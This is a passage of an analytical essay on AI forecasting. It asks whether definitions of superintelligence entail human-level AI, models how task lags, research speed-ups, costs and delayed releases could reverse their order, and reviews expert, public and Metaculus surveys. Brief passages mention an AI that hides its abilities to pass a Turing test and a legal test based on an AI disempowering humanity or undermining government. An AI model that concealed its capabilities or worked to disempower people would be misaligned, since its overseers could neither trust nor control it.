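The more demanding reading is that the machine leads at virtually all the tasks in each domain where it leads. Even then, the exceptions add up. If "virtually all" means 95% and the domains are the same size, a machine that leads at 95% of the tasks in 95% of the domains leads at

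0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

of all tasks. To reach 95% overall, it would need about 97.5% at both levels. So for the entailment to hold, the lead must extend to every task in a domain, or the standard for superintelligence must be somewhat higher than the standard for human-level AI.

Domains of unequal size cause another problem. Suppose 49 domains contain ten cognitive tasks each and a 50th contains 300. A machine that leads at every task in the first 49 leads in 98% of the domains but does only 490 of the 790 tasks, or 62%. Few people would divide human thought this unevenly on purpose, but a list that counts chess and "social life" as one domain each comes close.

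The 2014 definition also lists no specific abilities, unlike Sandberg and Bostrom's definition and the 1998 definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence that was weak only in social skills could therefore meet the 2014 definition but not Sandberg and Bostrom's, whatever percentages the reader chose.

I expect most readers of both definitions to overlook these differences, so the entailment probably holds as people ordinarily understand the definitions. A forecaster can make it certain by defining both milestones in terms of tasks and using the same percentage for each.

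### Metaculus's superintelligence

The Metaculus definition covers much more than Bostrom's. It includes any task that humans could perform in 2021, and its examples include top-level physical sports, preparing and serving food, providing psychotherapy and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize. An intellect without hands would not meet it unless it could build robots. The 2021 limit matters little, unless work has since appeared that nobody could have done then.

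Metaculus's definition is less demanding on performance in that its AI need only equal the best humans, while HLMI requires machines to be "better" than human workers. Whether equaling the best humans satisfies HLMI depends on which workers the comparison includes. If machines must beat workers in general, an AI that equals the best of them passes easily. Zhang and Dafoe read the definition as requiring machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. On that reading, an AI that made violins as well as the best living maker would fall short, because that person would still be its equal.

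On either reading, superintelligence as Metaculus defines it doesn't entail HLMI, because HLMI has a cost condition and Metaculus sets no price limit. An AI that spends days building a special robot to serve each meal could be a superintelligence and still cost more than a waiter. If it later brought the price down, HLMI would arrive after superintelligence.

A superintelligence that meets Metaculus's definition by matching the best humans would also meet LEAP's performance standard for AGI, because LEAP compares AI with a strong professional, and the best people in an occupation normally outperform such a person. Metaculus's "any task" also covers all the non-physical work that LEAP counts. The entailment fails only on price and availability. If the developer of Metaculus's superintelligence never sold access to it, LEAP's AGI would not have arrived.

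### A definition for a law

Accounts of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act differ on how it defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary requires only that a system match people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill text requires a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story, says only that the system "exceeds human cognitive ability".

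Under the sponsors' summary, the usual entailment is reversed. A machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Every human-level machine by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition is therefore a superintelligence by the summary's, while a system that matches people in a broad but much smaller range is a superintelligence without being human-level. With these two definitions, H entails S, and

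P(H by *t*) ≤ P(S by *t*), for every year *t*.

A careful forecaster would have to predict superintelligence before human-level AI, or both in the same year. This order is far from ordinary usage. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses AGI, which "could equal human reasoning".

Under Stan's version, human-level AI no longer implies superintelligence, because a machine that only equals people doesn't beat them. Superintelligence still doesn't imply human-level AI, though. A system that beats people at 60% of cognitive tasks and fails at the rest would be banned as superintelligent, but it wouldn't meet the human-level standard of being able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks.

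The summary also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to show the relevant abilities, so a model might legally count as a superintelligence before anyone has modified it to match a human worker.

Under all these accounts, a system also qualifies as a superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A definition with two ways to qualify entails human-level AI only if each of them does. Disempowering humanity would require formidable abilities, perhaps in hacking, persuasion and weapons design, but not skill at translating poetry or teaching children. The sponsors' summary includes "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, which might require less still. Because of this test, the definitions would not entail human-level AI even if the other test required superiority at every cognitive task.

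The definition in the 2025 Senate bill, as LegisLetter describes it, requires a system to meet every one of its conditions. A system that does so must match human cognition across most domains, so it would count as human-level AI under any definition that requires no more than that.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would also prohibit some systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and would make it illegal to develop, own or deploy a system with any one of them. The sponsors have said that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI.

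"Could lead to" expresses a prediction about technology, not an entailment. A program that speeds up AI research may be useless at everything else, so it needn't be human-level AI, let alone superintelligence. The sponsors have good reason to set a low threshold, since a law that applied only once a machine had surpassed everyone at everything might come too late. But that threshold makes the legal term a poor guide to what forecasters mean by superintelligence.

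### Superintelligence in one field

In June 2025, Microsoft published *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, an article about a system for diagnosing difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed up to 85.5% of them correctly. A group of practising doctors averaged 20%, though they had to work without the colleagues, textbooks or AI tools that most doctors would use for a hard case.

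"Medical superintelligence" entails none of the definitions of human-level AI in the table, because a machine could be far better than every doctor at all of medicine and still be unable to draft a contract or design a bridge. It entails at most human-level performance in medicine, and less if the term covers only diagnosis, since doctors also operate, examine patients and persuade them to take their medication.

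Doing all of a doctor's work might require a great deal of general ability, since a doctor has to understand what a frightened patient is trying to describe. If understanding language is AI-complete, a machine that could do this work would probably be close to human level in other fields too, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

If being far better than every human in one field counts as superintelligence, chess programs have been superintelligent for years. Bostrom wrote his definition to exclude such programs. A forecaster who asks when superintelligence will arrive should therefore treat "medical superintelligence", which also covers only one field, as a different milestone.

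Other company phrases don't limit superintelligence to a particular field. Meta, for example, has used "personal superintelligence" for AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. "Personal" describes whom the system serves, so the phrase doesn't specify how many tasks the system must do or how well. Whether it entails human-level AI depends on which definition of superintelligence the reader uses.

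## Whether superintelligence could arrive before human-level AI

Most pairs in the table of verdicts allow superintelligence without human-level AI, but that doesn't make it likely that superintelligence would arrive first. For that to happen, machines would have to be far ahead of people at nearly everything while still falling short at something on the human-level list. Whether AI could develop that way is a question about technology.

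### The argument from the last task

The case for the reverse order has five steps:

1. Machines reach human level at different tasks at different times.
2. The last few tasks lag years behind the rest.
3. If human-level AI must cover every task, it arrives only when machines can do the last one.
4. If superintelligence must cover only virtually all tasks, it can arrive without the last few.
5. Machines move far ahead of people at the other tasks before they catch up at the last one.

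The two statements about coverage follow from the definitions, and the other three are predictions. Few people would dispute that machines reach human level in different skills at different times. Computers were better than people at arithmetic decades before they could hold a conversation. Katja Grace concluded in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) that if an AI's skills develop at different rates, many of them will be far past human level by the time it has every human skill.

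Luke Muehlhauser, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning to jobs in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015, updated 2016). He tightened Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to require a machine that matches the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He wrote that wherever the threshold is set, the machine will probably be vastly superhuman at "many or most other occupations" by the time it reaches human level at the last one required. He credited Grace with a spider chart that illustrates this, with one spoke for each skill.

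Muehlhauser was describing the moment when human-level AI arrives, not predicting that superintelligence would come first, and "many or most" occupations may be fewer than virtually all. But his description is close to one in which superintelligence does come first. If a machine is vastly superhuman at 97% of occupations on the day it matches people at the last one, it was probably vastly superhuman at that 97% the day before, when it was not yet human-level.

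The weakest step may be the one that has AI moving far ahead of humans soon enough. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) asks how long AI would take to get from a normal human's level to Einstein's, and finds that comparing brain sizes gives no simple reason to expect a quick climb. In chess the climb was slow. A program first competed in human tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years later, by only one point over six games.

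### A model with 100 tasks

Suppose both milestones refer to the same list of 100 tasks. Machines reach human level at the 95th task in year 10 and at the 100th in year 25. At each task, they need another five years to greatly exceed humans.

| Tasks that the definition covers | Human-level AI arrives | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | Year 10 | Year 15 |
| All 100 | Year 25 | Year 30 |

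A forecaster who requires 95 tasks for superintelligence and all 100 for human-level AI should expect superintelligence in year 15, ten years before human-level AI. If both definitions require the same number of tasks, whether 95 or 100, human-level AI comes five years before superintelligence. The technology is the same in all these cases, so superintelligence comes first only when its definition requires fewer tasks.

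For the general condition, let h(k) be the year in which machines reach human level at the k-th task, counting in the order they master them, and let g be the number of years they then need to greatly exceed humans. Superintelligence that covers k tasks arrives in year h(k) + g, and human-level AI that covers m tasks arrives in year h(m). Superintelligence comes first when

h(k) + g < h(m), or equivalently g < h(m) − h(k).

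Superintelligence can therefore arrive first only if the final tasks lag by more than g, the time machines take to go from matching humans to leading them by a wide margin. In the model, the lag is 15 years and g is five. If g were 30 years, as long as the climb in chess, superintelligence would arrive in year 40, 15 years after human-level AI, even with the same lag.

If superintelligence covers at least as many tasks as human-level AI, h(m) − h(k) is zero or negative. Since g can't be negative, superintelligence can't come first. This holds even if g varies by task, because machines that greatly exceed humans at 95 tasks have also reached human level at those tasks.

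The definition of human-level AI affects g. If it means matching a typical worker, machines must then surpass every expert before they can build a large lead, which may take a long time. If it means matching the best expert, some of that progress comes before human level, so g is shorter. But the last task also takes longer, because machines must match the best person at it rather than a typical one.

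### Uneven abilities in 2026

Current AI has jagged capabilities, far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. The year's results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Kelly and colleagues cite a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

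Kelly and colleagues mention such results in the introduction to *Humanity's First Exam*, their test of easy questions. They began with social media posts of new models making elementary mistakes, and used a pilot set of 500 questions to separate the skills involved. They then wrote new questions that each tested one skill. A question was eligible only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. It also had to be simple to explain and solvable with common sense, and a failure had to look absurd.

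The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family consists of an original question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on four attempts each, so a single mistake in 16 answers fails it. Because of this rule, the five best models averaged only 85.8%, despite high scores on a single try.

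The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and passed 92.4% of families. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, since 0.978 to the 16th power is 0.70. Its mistakes must therefore be concentrated in relatively few families. The lagging-task argument predicts such persistent weak spots.

The top five models scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so they can do all these things, but not dependably. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the exam kept only questions that at least three of the four raters got right. The best models did better than the raters on single attempts, on questions chosen partly because other models had failed them. A fair comparison of consistency would need people to give all 16 answers as well.

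The exam is better evidence that machines' abilities are uneven than that they are years behind people at anything, because one round of testing can't measure how long a weakness will last. It also leaves out physical work and multi-step work with tools, so it may not include the tasks with the longest lags. The proofs show great strength in mathematics, but the argument requires machines to be far ahead of people at virtually everything except the tasks where they lag, and in 2026 they are not.

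Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) lists 31% for misjudging positions, directions or paths and 23% for miscounting objects. Images appear in 58% of the questions (316 of 544), so the make-up of the exam explains only part of this. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that it describes as "human-easy by construction and model-hard by evaluation", also finds consistent weaknesses. If its questions were chosen because people find them easy, and not because models fail them, its results are less open to the objection that the questions were picked to produce failures.

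Poor vision would be a problem for the lagging-task argument, because so many jobs depend on vision. Suppose that ten of the 100 tasks in the model need dependable vision, and machines reach human level at those ten only in year 25. The 95th task to reach human level is then one of the ten, so superintelligence covering 95 tasks arrives in year 30, five years after human-level AI covering all 100. For superintelligence to come first, the lasting weaknesses must be confined to a handful of tasks, as in the example of the machine that was bad only at sign language and sheet music.

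### Could a superintelligence fill its own gaps?

A superintelligence with a few weaknesses might not keep them for long, because it could study the missing skill or build another machine that has it. Bostrom's 2014 book uses the term "indirect reach" for everything an intellect could do after developing new technology, including new kinds of intellect. Bostrom argues that his three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because each could eventually create the other two.

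A superintelligence that interprets sign language badly could collect recordings, design a better vision system and train a separate program to interpret. That would be enough for Grace and colleagues' HLMI, which refers to "machines" in the plural, so the superintelligence would not have to improve itself. Genewein and colleagues warn that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might, for example, be unable to cure ageing. But human workers can already do every task on the human-level list, including interpreting sign language, so an impassable physical barrier is unlikely.

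Indirect reach, however, sets no limit on how long a task may take. Bostrom observes that humans have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, provided that we can eventually build one. In that sense, the last task on the list was already within human reach in 1950. The reply also needs a claim about speed to show that human-level AI would quickly follow superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, running as 10,000 copies. Multiplied out, that is equivalent to a million researchers, but they point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In the 100-task model, a tenfold speed-up from year 15 would bring human-level AI forward from year 25 to year 16. Superintelligence would then arrive one year before human-level AI instead of ten.

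The speed-up would probably begin earlier, since machines that match people at 95 tasks can already help with research. If all progress after year 10 is five times as fast, superintelligence arrives in year 11 and human-level AI in year 13, so the gap shrinks to two years. Superintelligence still comes first, because a speed-up that affects everything equally changes the dates but not their order. The order would change only if faster research helped with the lagging tasks more than with the rest.

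When only a few tasks still require people, those tasks become bottlenecks, and Genewein and colleagues expect the economic pressure to automate them to increase. For example, developers who had neglected sign language while programming was an easier way to make money would then have a reason to work on it.

The wording of HLMI further shortens the period in which superintelligence could exist without human-level AI. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could implement it in less than a year. If the same rule applies to HLMI as a whole, and a lab with a superintelligence could fill every gap within eleven months, HLMI arrives no later than the superintelligence. This holds even if the lab uses the superintelligence for something else, because HLMI requires only feasibility. The Metaculus definition of superintelligence makes a similar allowance, giving the system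 seven days to learn.

The reply is weakest when the superintelligence lacks the ability it would need to fill its other gaps. Muehlhauser allowed that AI might not rush past most human-level milestones if the skills most relevant to improving AI were the last to reach human level. A superintelligence that was poor at AI research, or that could not learn after its training, would have to rely on people to fix its weaknesses. Such a machine is conceivable, but AI research draws on programming, mathematics and experimental design, and a machine far better than everyone at all three would probably be good at AI research too.

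### Tasks that take time

More intelligence does not speed up every part of a job. A superintelligence might design a robot electrician in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the parts, assemble the robot and test it on jobs such as drilling into old walls. Genewein and colleagues leave progress in general robotics out of their forecasts, so their reasons for expecting rapid progress in AI may not apply to robots that do physical work.

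Suppose that human-level AI would normally follow superintelligence after D years, and that r of those years consist of steps nobody can hurry. If a superintelligence makes the rest of the work a times as fast, the inversion lasts

r + (D − r) / a years.

With the ten-year inversion from the model and a tenfold speed-up, the results are:

| Years that nobody can hurry | Length of the inversion |
|---|---|
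| 0 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 5.5 years |
| 8 | 8.2 years |

A faster machine makes little difference once the fixed steps take up most of the time. If those steps take five years, even a thousandfold speed-up would leave an inversion of just over five years.

Few tasks, if any, seem to need many such years. HLMI doesn't require a robot in every home. One working design may be enough to make house wiring feasible, although meeting the price condition might require a factory. Robots can also practise in parallel and copy what they learn, while each human apprentice has to learn the skills anew.

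People can start work that gives slow feedback without waiting for the results. A forester may not know for decades whether a planting scheme was good, but can learn from records and older colleagues. A machine could use the same records, and it only has to do better than human foresters, not predict how the trees will turn out. Skills that nobody has written down, such as a violin maker's feel for wood, are more likely to cause a long delay, because the machine would have to learn them from a few practitioners or by trial and error on many violins.

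An inversion of a few months or years is therefore believable where human-level AI includes physical work. One lasting decades would require a stubborn task that a superintelligence, with every incentive to solve it, could barely speed up. Nothing in the definitions excludes that. But a forecaster who thinks that human-level AI would follow superintelligence within L years, whatever else happens, must accept that

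P(H by *t* + L) ≥ P(S by *t*), for every year *t*.

The forecaster's median for human-level AI can then be at most L years later than their median for superintelligence. Someone whose median for human-level AI is 30 years later than their median for superintelligence must accept a real possibility that human-level AI will arrive decades after superintelligence.

### Waiting for a lower price or a public release

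Superintelligence could also arrive first because the machines are initially too expensive to count as human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. The superintelligence in the earlier example did an hour's worth of human work for $100, while a call-centre worker cost $20. At a fourfold yearly reduction, it would match the worker's cost in about 14 months. A machine at Muehlhauser's limit of 10,000 times the human cost would take nearly seven years to become as cheap as a person.

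Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if some bottlenecks persist, the people with the remaining scarce abilities could capture most of the economic gains. Wages would then rise for the few workers whom machines could not yet undercut, so machines could meet HLMI's price condition sooner. The delay from running costs therefore looks short, unless the first superintelligence is extraordinarily expensive.

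LEAP's AGI must be commercially available, so its arrival can depend on a company's decision to sell. Suppose that a developer's private system reaches LEAP's standard of performance and price, the developer waits d years before selling anything that good, and no competitor gets there sooner. If the private system becomes a superintelligence g years after it reaches that standard, superintelligence comes first whenever

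d > g.

If g is five years, the developer would have to keep a very profitable product off the market for more than five years. Few companies would do that voluntarily, though a government might force them to. But if AI research speeds up enough to cut g to three months, a six-month safety review would be enough for superintelligence to arrive before LEAP's AGI. Faster progress therefore makes an inversion caused by a delayed release more likely, although it shortens one caused by a lagging task.

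## What surveys asked about the interval and what people answered

Some definitions allow superintelligence to arrive before human-level AI, so a careful forecaster might predict that order. Respondents can give that prediction if a survey asks for a separate date for each milestone, but an interval question, which asks how long after human-level AI superintelligence will arrive, assumes that human-level AI comes first.

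Many early polls asked about only one milestone. In the early 1970s, according to Müller and Bostrom, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would show "intelligence at adult human level". In 2007 the entrepreneur Bruce Klein asked online when AI would surpass human-level intelligence and received 888 answers. Neither poll shows which milestone people expected first.

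The surveys below asked about both milestones. Most are from 2023 or earlier, before the AI systems of the past two years were released, so their numbers are more useful as evidence of how people understood the questions than as forecasts.

### Four milestones at a 2009 conference

The 2009 conference survey asked 21 experts, 17 of whom were actively doing AI research, to estimate when AI would pass a school exam, pass a Turing test, do Nobel-quality research, and go beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*). Experts gave a separate date for each milestone, so they could have put superhuman intelligence first.

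The experts surveyed by Goertzel and colleagues agreed that superhuman intelligence would arrive last or at the same time as other milestones. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which were the Turing test, the third-grade exam and Nobel-quality science, and this surprised the researchers. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would come before the Turing test, because a machine trying to pass for a person must "skillfully hide" its mental superiority. Another expected the third-grade exam to come early, because advances in language processing might be enough for a machine to pass it without being as intelligent as a child. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal article on the survey, also reports strong disagreement about the "timing and ordering of key milestones".

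If a machine must conceal its abilities to pass a Turing test, it might become superhuman before it learns to conceal them. Superintelligence would then arrive before human-level AI, if human-level AI is defined by the Turing test. The experts who distrusted the test apparently did not take their argument about hiding superiority that far.

The article describes the last milestone as "going beyond the human level", which suggests that AI must reach the human level first. If the survey form used similar words, they may partly explain why respondents agreed. The survey had only 21 respondents, all from a conference devoted to AGI, so it is weak evidence about what experts in general would have answered.

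### Müller and Bostrom's interval question

In their survey of 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked for dates for HLMI but not for superintelligence. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, then asked how likely it was that machine intelligence greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within two years and within 30 years "thereafter". Respondents chose each probability from a list that rose from 0% in steps of one percentage point.

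Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses. The median answers differed considerably between the groups:

| Group | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
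| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

Müller and Bostrom's overall median of 75% for superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI is higher than the median in three of the four groups, because people from the AGI conferences gave 42% of the responses and were far more confident than the rest. The median among the most cited authors was 50%.

According to the paper's abstract, experts expect that systems "will move on to superintelligence" in less than 30 years. But the survey question was only about whether a superintelligence would exist, and it could have been a different machine with no connection to the first HLMI.

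Respondents also had to assume that HLMI existed when they answered the interval question, although 28 of them (16.5%) said they would never be 90% confident that it did. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased.

### What someone who expects superintelligence first would answer

"Within two years thereafter" is ambiguous for anyone who thinks superintelligence might already exist when HLMI arrives. It could mean that superintelligence will exist by the end of the two years, in which case someone certain that it will come before HLMI should answer 100%. The same person should answer 0% if the phrase means that superintelligence will arrive during those two years.

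These are the answers that four people, each certain of their view, would give for two years and 30 years:

| When they expect superintelligence | If asked whether it exists by then | If asked whether it arrives in that period |
|---|---|---|
| Before HLMI | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| A few months after HLMI | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Ten years after HLMI | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Never | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

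In the survey results, someone who expects superintelligence first therefore looks the same as either someone who expects an extremely fast intelligence explosion or someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

Most people are less certain, but the same problem affects their answers. Let *b* be the probability that superintelligence comes before HLMI and *e* the probability that it comes within two years after HLMI. The answer for two years is *b* + *e* on the first reading and *e* on the second. A forecaster with *b* = 20% and *e* = 10%, who gives another 45% to the rest of the 30 years, would answer 30% for two years and 75% for 30 years on the first reading, but 10% and 55% on the second.

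The answers still set a limit on *b*. Suppose a respondent answered 10% for two years and 75% for 30 years, the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey. If they were estimating whether superintelligence would exist by then, the 10% includes *b*, so *b* is at most 10%. If they were estimating when it would arrive, the 75% excludes *b*, so *b* is at most 25%. For answers *x* and *y*, in percent, *b* is therefore at most the larger of *x* and 100 − *y*. A respondent with these answers could have given superintelligence at most a 25% chance of coming first.

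Müller and Bostrom used a format in their next question that would have avoided the ambiguity. It asked whether HLMI would be good or bad for humanity, and respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, with the total shown in green if it was correct and red if not. The interval question could have offered four outcomes in the same way: superintelligence before HLMI, within two years after it, between two and 30 years after, and later or never.

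### The same question in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Katja Grace and her collaborators put a similar interval question to much larger groups. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, which took place in May and June 2016. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. Later rounds drew responses from 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

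Published descriptions of the question don't all match. The 2017 paper says that respondents gave the probability of AI performing vastly better than humans "in all tasks" two years after HLMI. The question printed in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) refers to machine intelligence that is "vastly better than humans at all professions", which a note in brackets explains as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) prints the same wording. The journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, by Grace and colleagues, has "all professions" in its text and "all tasks" in a chart caption.

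Respondents in 2022 and 2023 therefore answered about professions, and those in 2016 very probably did too, since AI Impacts says almost all the questions were identical. Asking about professions rather than tasks may matter, because the same surveys' forecasts for automating every task and for automating every occupation differed by more than sixty years.

The median answers in all four surveys were:

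| Survey | Responses | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

The last three figures in the responses column are for the whole survey. Each participant saw only some of the questions, and in 2023 only 282 people answered this one.

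The median answer for the two-year interval was 10% in every survey, even though the definitions changed a lot between 2013 and 2016. The definition of HLMI went from matching a typical human in most professions to beating human workers at every task, and the definition of superintelligence went from covering most professions to covering all of them. Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but neither interval median changed. Respondents may have had a stable view of what would follow HLMI, whenever it came, or many of them may have used 10% as a convenient number for "unlikely" without working through the definitions.

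Respondents also disagreed despite the common median. In 2016, the middle half of their answers for the two-year interval ranged from 1% to 25%.

The fall in the 30-year median from 75% to 50% is hard to attribute to the new definitions, because the respondents also changed. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave the same 30-year median as the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The enthusiasts from the AGI conferences, who had raised the earlier figure, were no longer a large part of the sample.

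### "Vastly more capable or vastly cheaper"

Under the note in brackets, a machine that is vastly more capable than people at every profession counts as superintelligence even if it costs more than a call-centre worker, although that cost would stop it from being HLMI. The survey's definitions therefore allow superintelligence to come before HLMI, but the interval question gave respondents no clear way to predict that order.

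The word "or" also makes it easier for superintelligence to follow HLMI quickly, since a large fall in price might be enough. If computing costs fall at least fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, machines that do a job slightly more cheaply than people when HLMI arrives would do it for less than a sixteenth of what people cost two years later. If that counts as "vastly cheaper", machines would soon meet the condition in any profession where computing is the main expense. Professions that need robots might take longer, because motors and metal don't get cheaper as quickly.

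In his commentary on the 2023 results, Mowshowitz writes that AI is vastly better than humans "zero (0) years after HLMI", since it can already do everything better. That goes too far, because the question requires machines to be vastly better at all professions. When they overtake people at the last task, their lead there may be tiny, even if they are far ahead at the rest. But his objection makes a median of 10% look low, because machines that beat people at every task, including AI research, would be in a good position to widen their lead within two years.

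Grace and colleagues also asked other participants how HLMI would affect technology in general. The median estimate of the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within 30. Both figures are higher than those for superintelligence. The answers are compatible, because machines might transform technology while remaining only modestly better than people in some professions. The difference suggests that respondents took "vastly better at all professions" to be a demanding standard.

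### Errors that the interval question could not catch

The same surveys provide some evidence of how often AI researchers misread questions about probability. For milestones such as HLMI, half the participants estimated the chance that machines would get there within each of three periods, for instance 10, 20 and 40 years. These chances can't go down as the period gets longer, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. Yet in 2023 about 200 of some 2,750 respondents, or 7%, gave a lower probability for a longer period on at least one milestone.

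Some respondents gave probabilities that added up to 100%, such as 50%, 30% and 20%. They may have thought the periods didn't overlap and given the chance of the milestone arriving in the first ten years, the next ten and the twenty after that. Grace and colleagues removed descending answers, as well as answers that added up to 100% from people who had given descending probabilities elsewhere.

Respondents could easily make the same mistake on the interval question. Someone who took "within thirty years" to exclude the first two years might answer 10% for two years and 60% for thirty, meaning a total of 70%. These answers would look normal because the second number is higher than the first. The researchers excluded no answers to this question in 2023, and they had no way to detect this kind of misreading.

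None of this cleaning could have removed answers that dated superintelligence before HLMI. The checks only compared each person's answers about a single milestone, and nobody gave dates for superintelligence.

The form of the question may also have made the interval look longer than respondents expected. For HLMI, half the participants gave probabilities for fixed periods and the other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023 the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The interval question always used fixed periods. If the same effect applies, asking how many years after HLMI superintelligence would have a 50% chance of existing would have produced shorter intervals.

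The survey has been run at least once more since then. Katja Grace wrote in an FAQ about the survey in October 2025 that she had led it for a fourth time in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". A review by Sarma and colleagues in April 2026 still took its date for HLMI from the 2023 survey.

### A survey of the American public

In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies the moral status of animals and AI, surveyed 1,099 American adults for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. It asked separately how many years it would be until each of several kinds of AI existed. The median answers were two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence.

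The survey gave no definitions, so respondents had to decide what each term meant. Many writers treat AGI and human-level AI as the same thing, but the public expected AGI three years before human-level AI. Some may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean something like the chatbots that had recently become popular, while "human-level" set a more obvious standard.

The equal medians for human-level AI and superintelligence are consistent with entailment, which allows both milestones to arrive together. But this form, unlike an interval question, let people put superintelligence first, and the medians don't show how many did. These invented answers from five people, in years from the date of the survey, have a median of five for both milestones:

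| Respondent | Human-level AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 10 | 3 |
| E | 20 | 2 |

Two of the five people, D and E, expect superintelligence first. If each person had given the same date for both, the medians would be identical and nobody would have inverted the dates. Finding the share of inverted answers in the AIMS survey would require comparing each respondent's two dates.

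Some inverted answers would be unsurprising in any large survey. If 7% of AI researchers gave probabilities that fell when they should have risen, a few members of the public will probably type a number in the wrong box or lose track of which milestone they are being asked about.

### Superintelligence before general AI on Metaculus

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users write questions and others forecast the answers. The site's definition of superintelligence covers any task people could do in 2021. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asked for the interval between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The wording doesn't allow a negative number of months, which a forecaster who expected superintelligence before weak AGI would need to give.

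In late October 2025 the estimate was 32.6 months, based on 332 forecasters. On a separate question, about 1,700 forecasters gave a median date of 27 September 2027 for the first weakly general AI. Adding 32.6 months to that date gives mid-June 2030 for superintelligence.

Metaculus also has a question about the first general AI system, without the word "weakly", which sets a higher standard. Its median at about that time was June 2033. Taken together, the three figures seem to predict superintelligence three years before general AI:

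| Milestone | Date | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | September 2027 | Median forecast |
| Superintelligence | June 2030 | Weak AGI plus 32.6 months |
| General AI | June 2033 | Median forecast |

This inversion is more puzzling than one between Bostrom's superintelligence and Grace and colleagues' HLMI. A machine that can equal the best human specialists at anything people could do in 2021 should be able to pass a test of general AI that a person could pass. If so, superintelligence cannot precede general AI at all, let alone by three years.

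The date for superintelligence is the sum of two medians, one for the date of weak AGI and one for the interval, so it may not be the median of anyone's forecast for superintelligence itself. The two medians also come from different groups, since about five times as many people forecast the date of weak AGI as forecast the interval. Those who forecast the interval may have been unusually interested in superintelligence and have expected all the milestones sooner.

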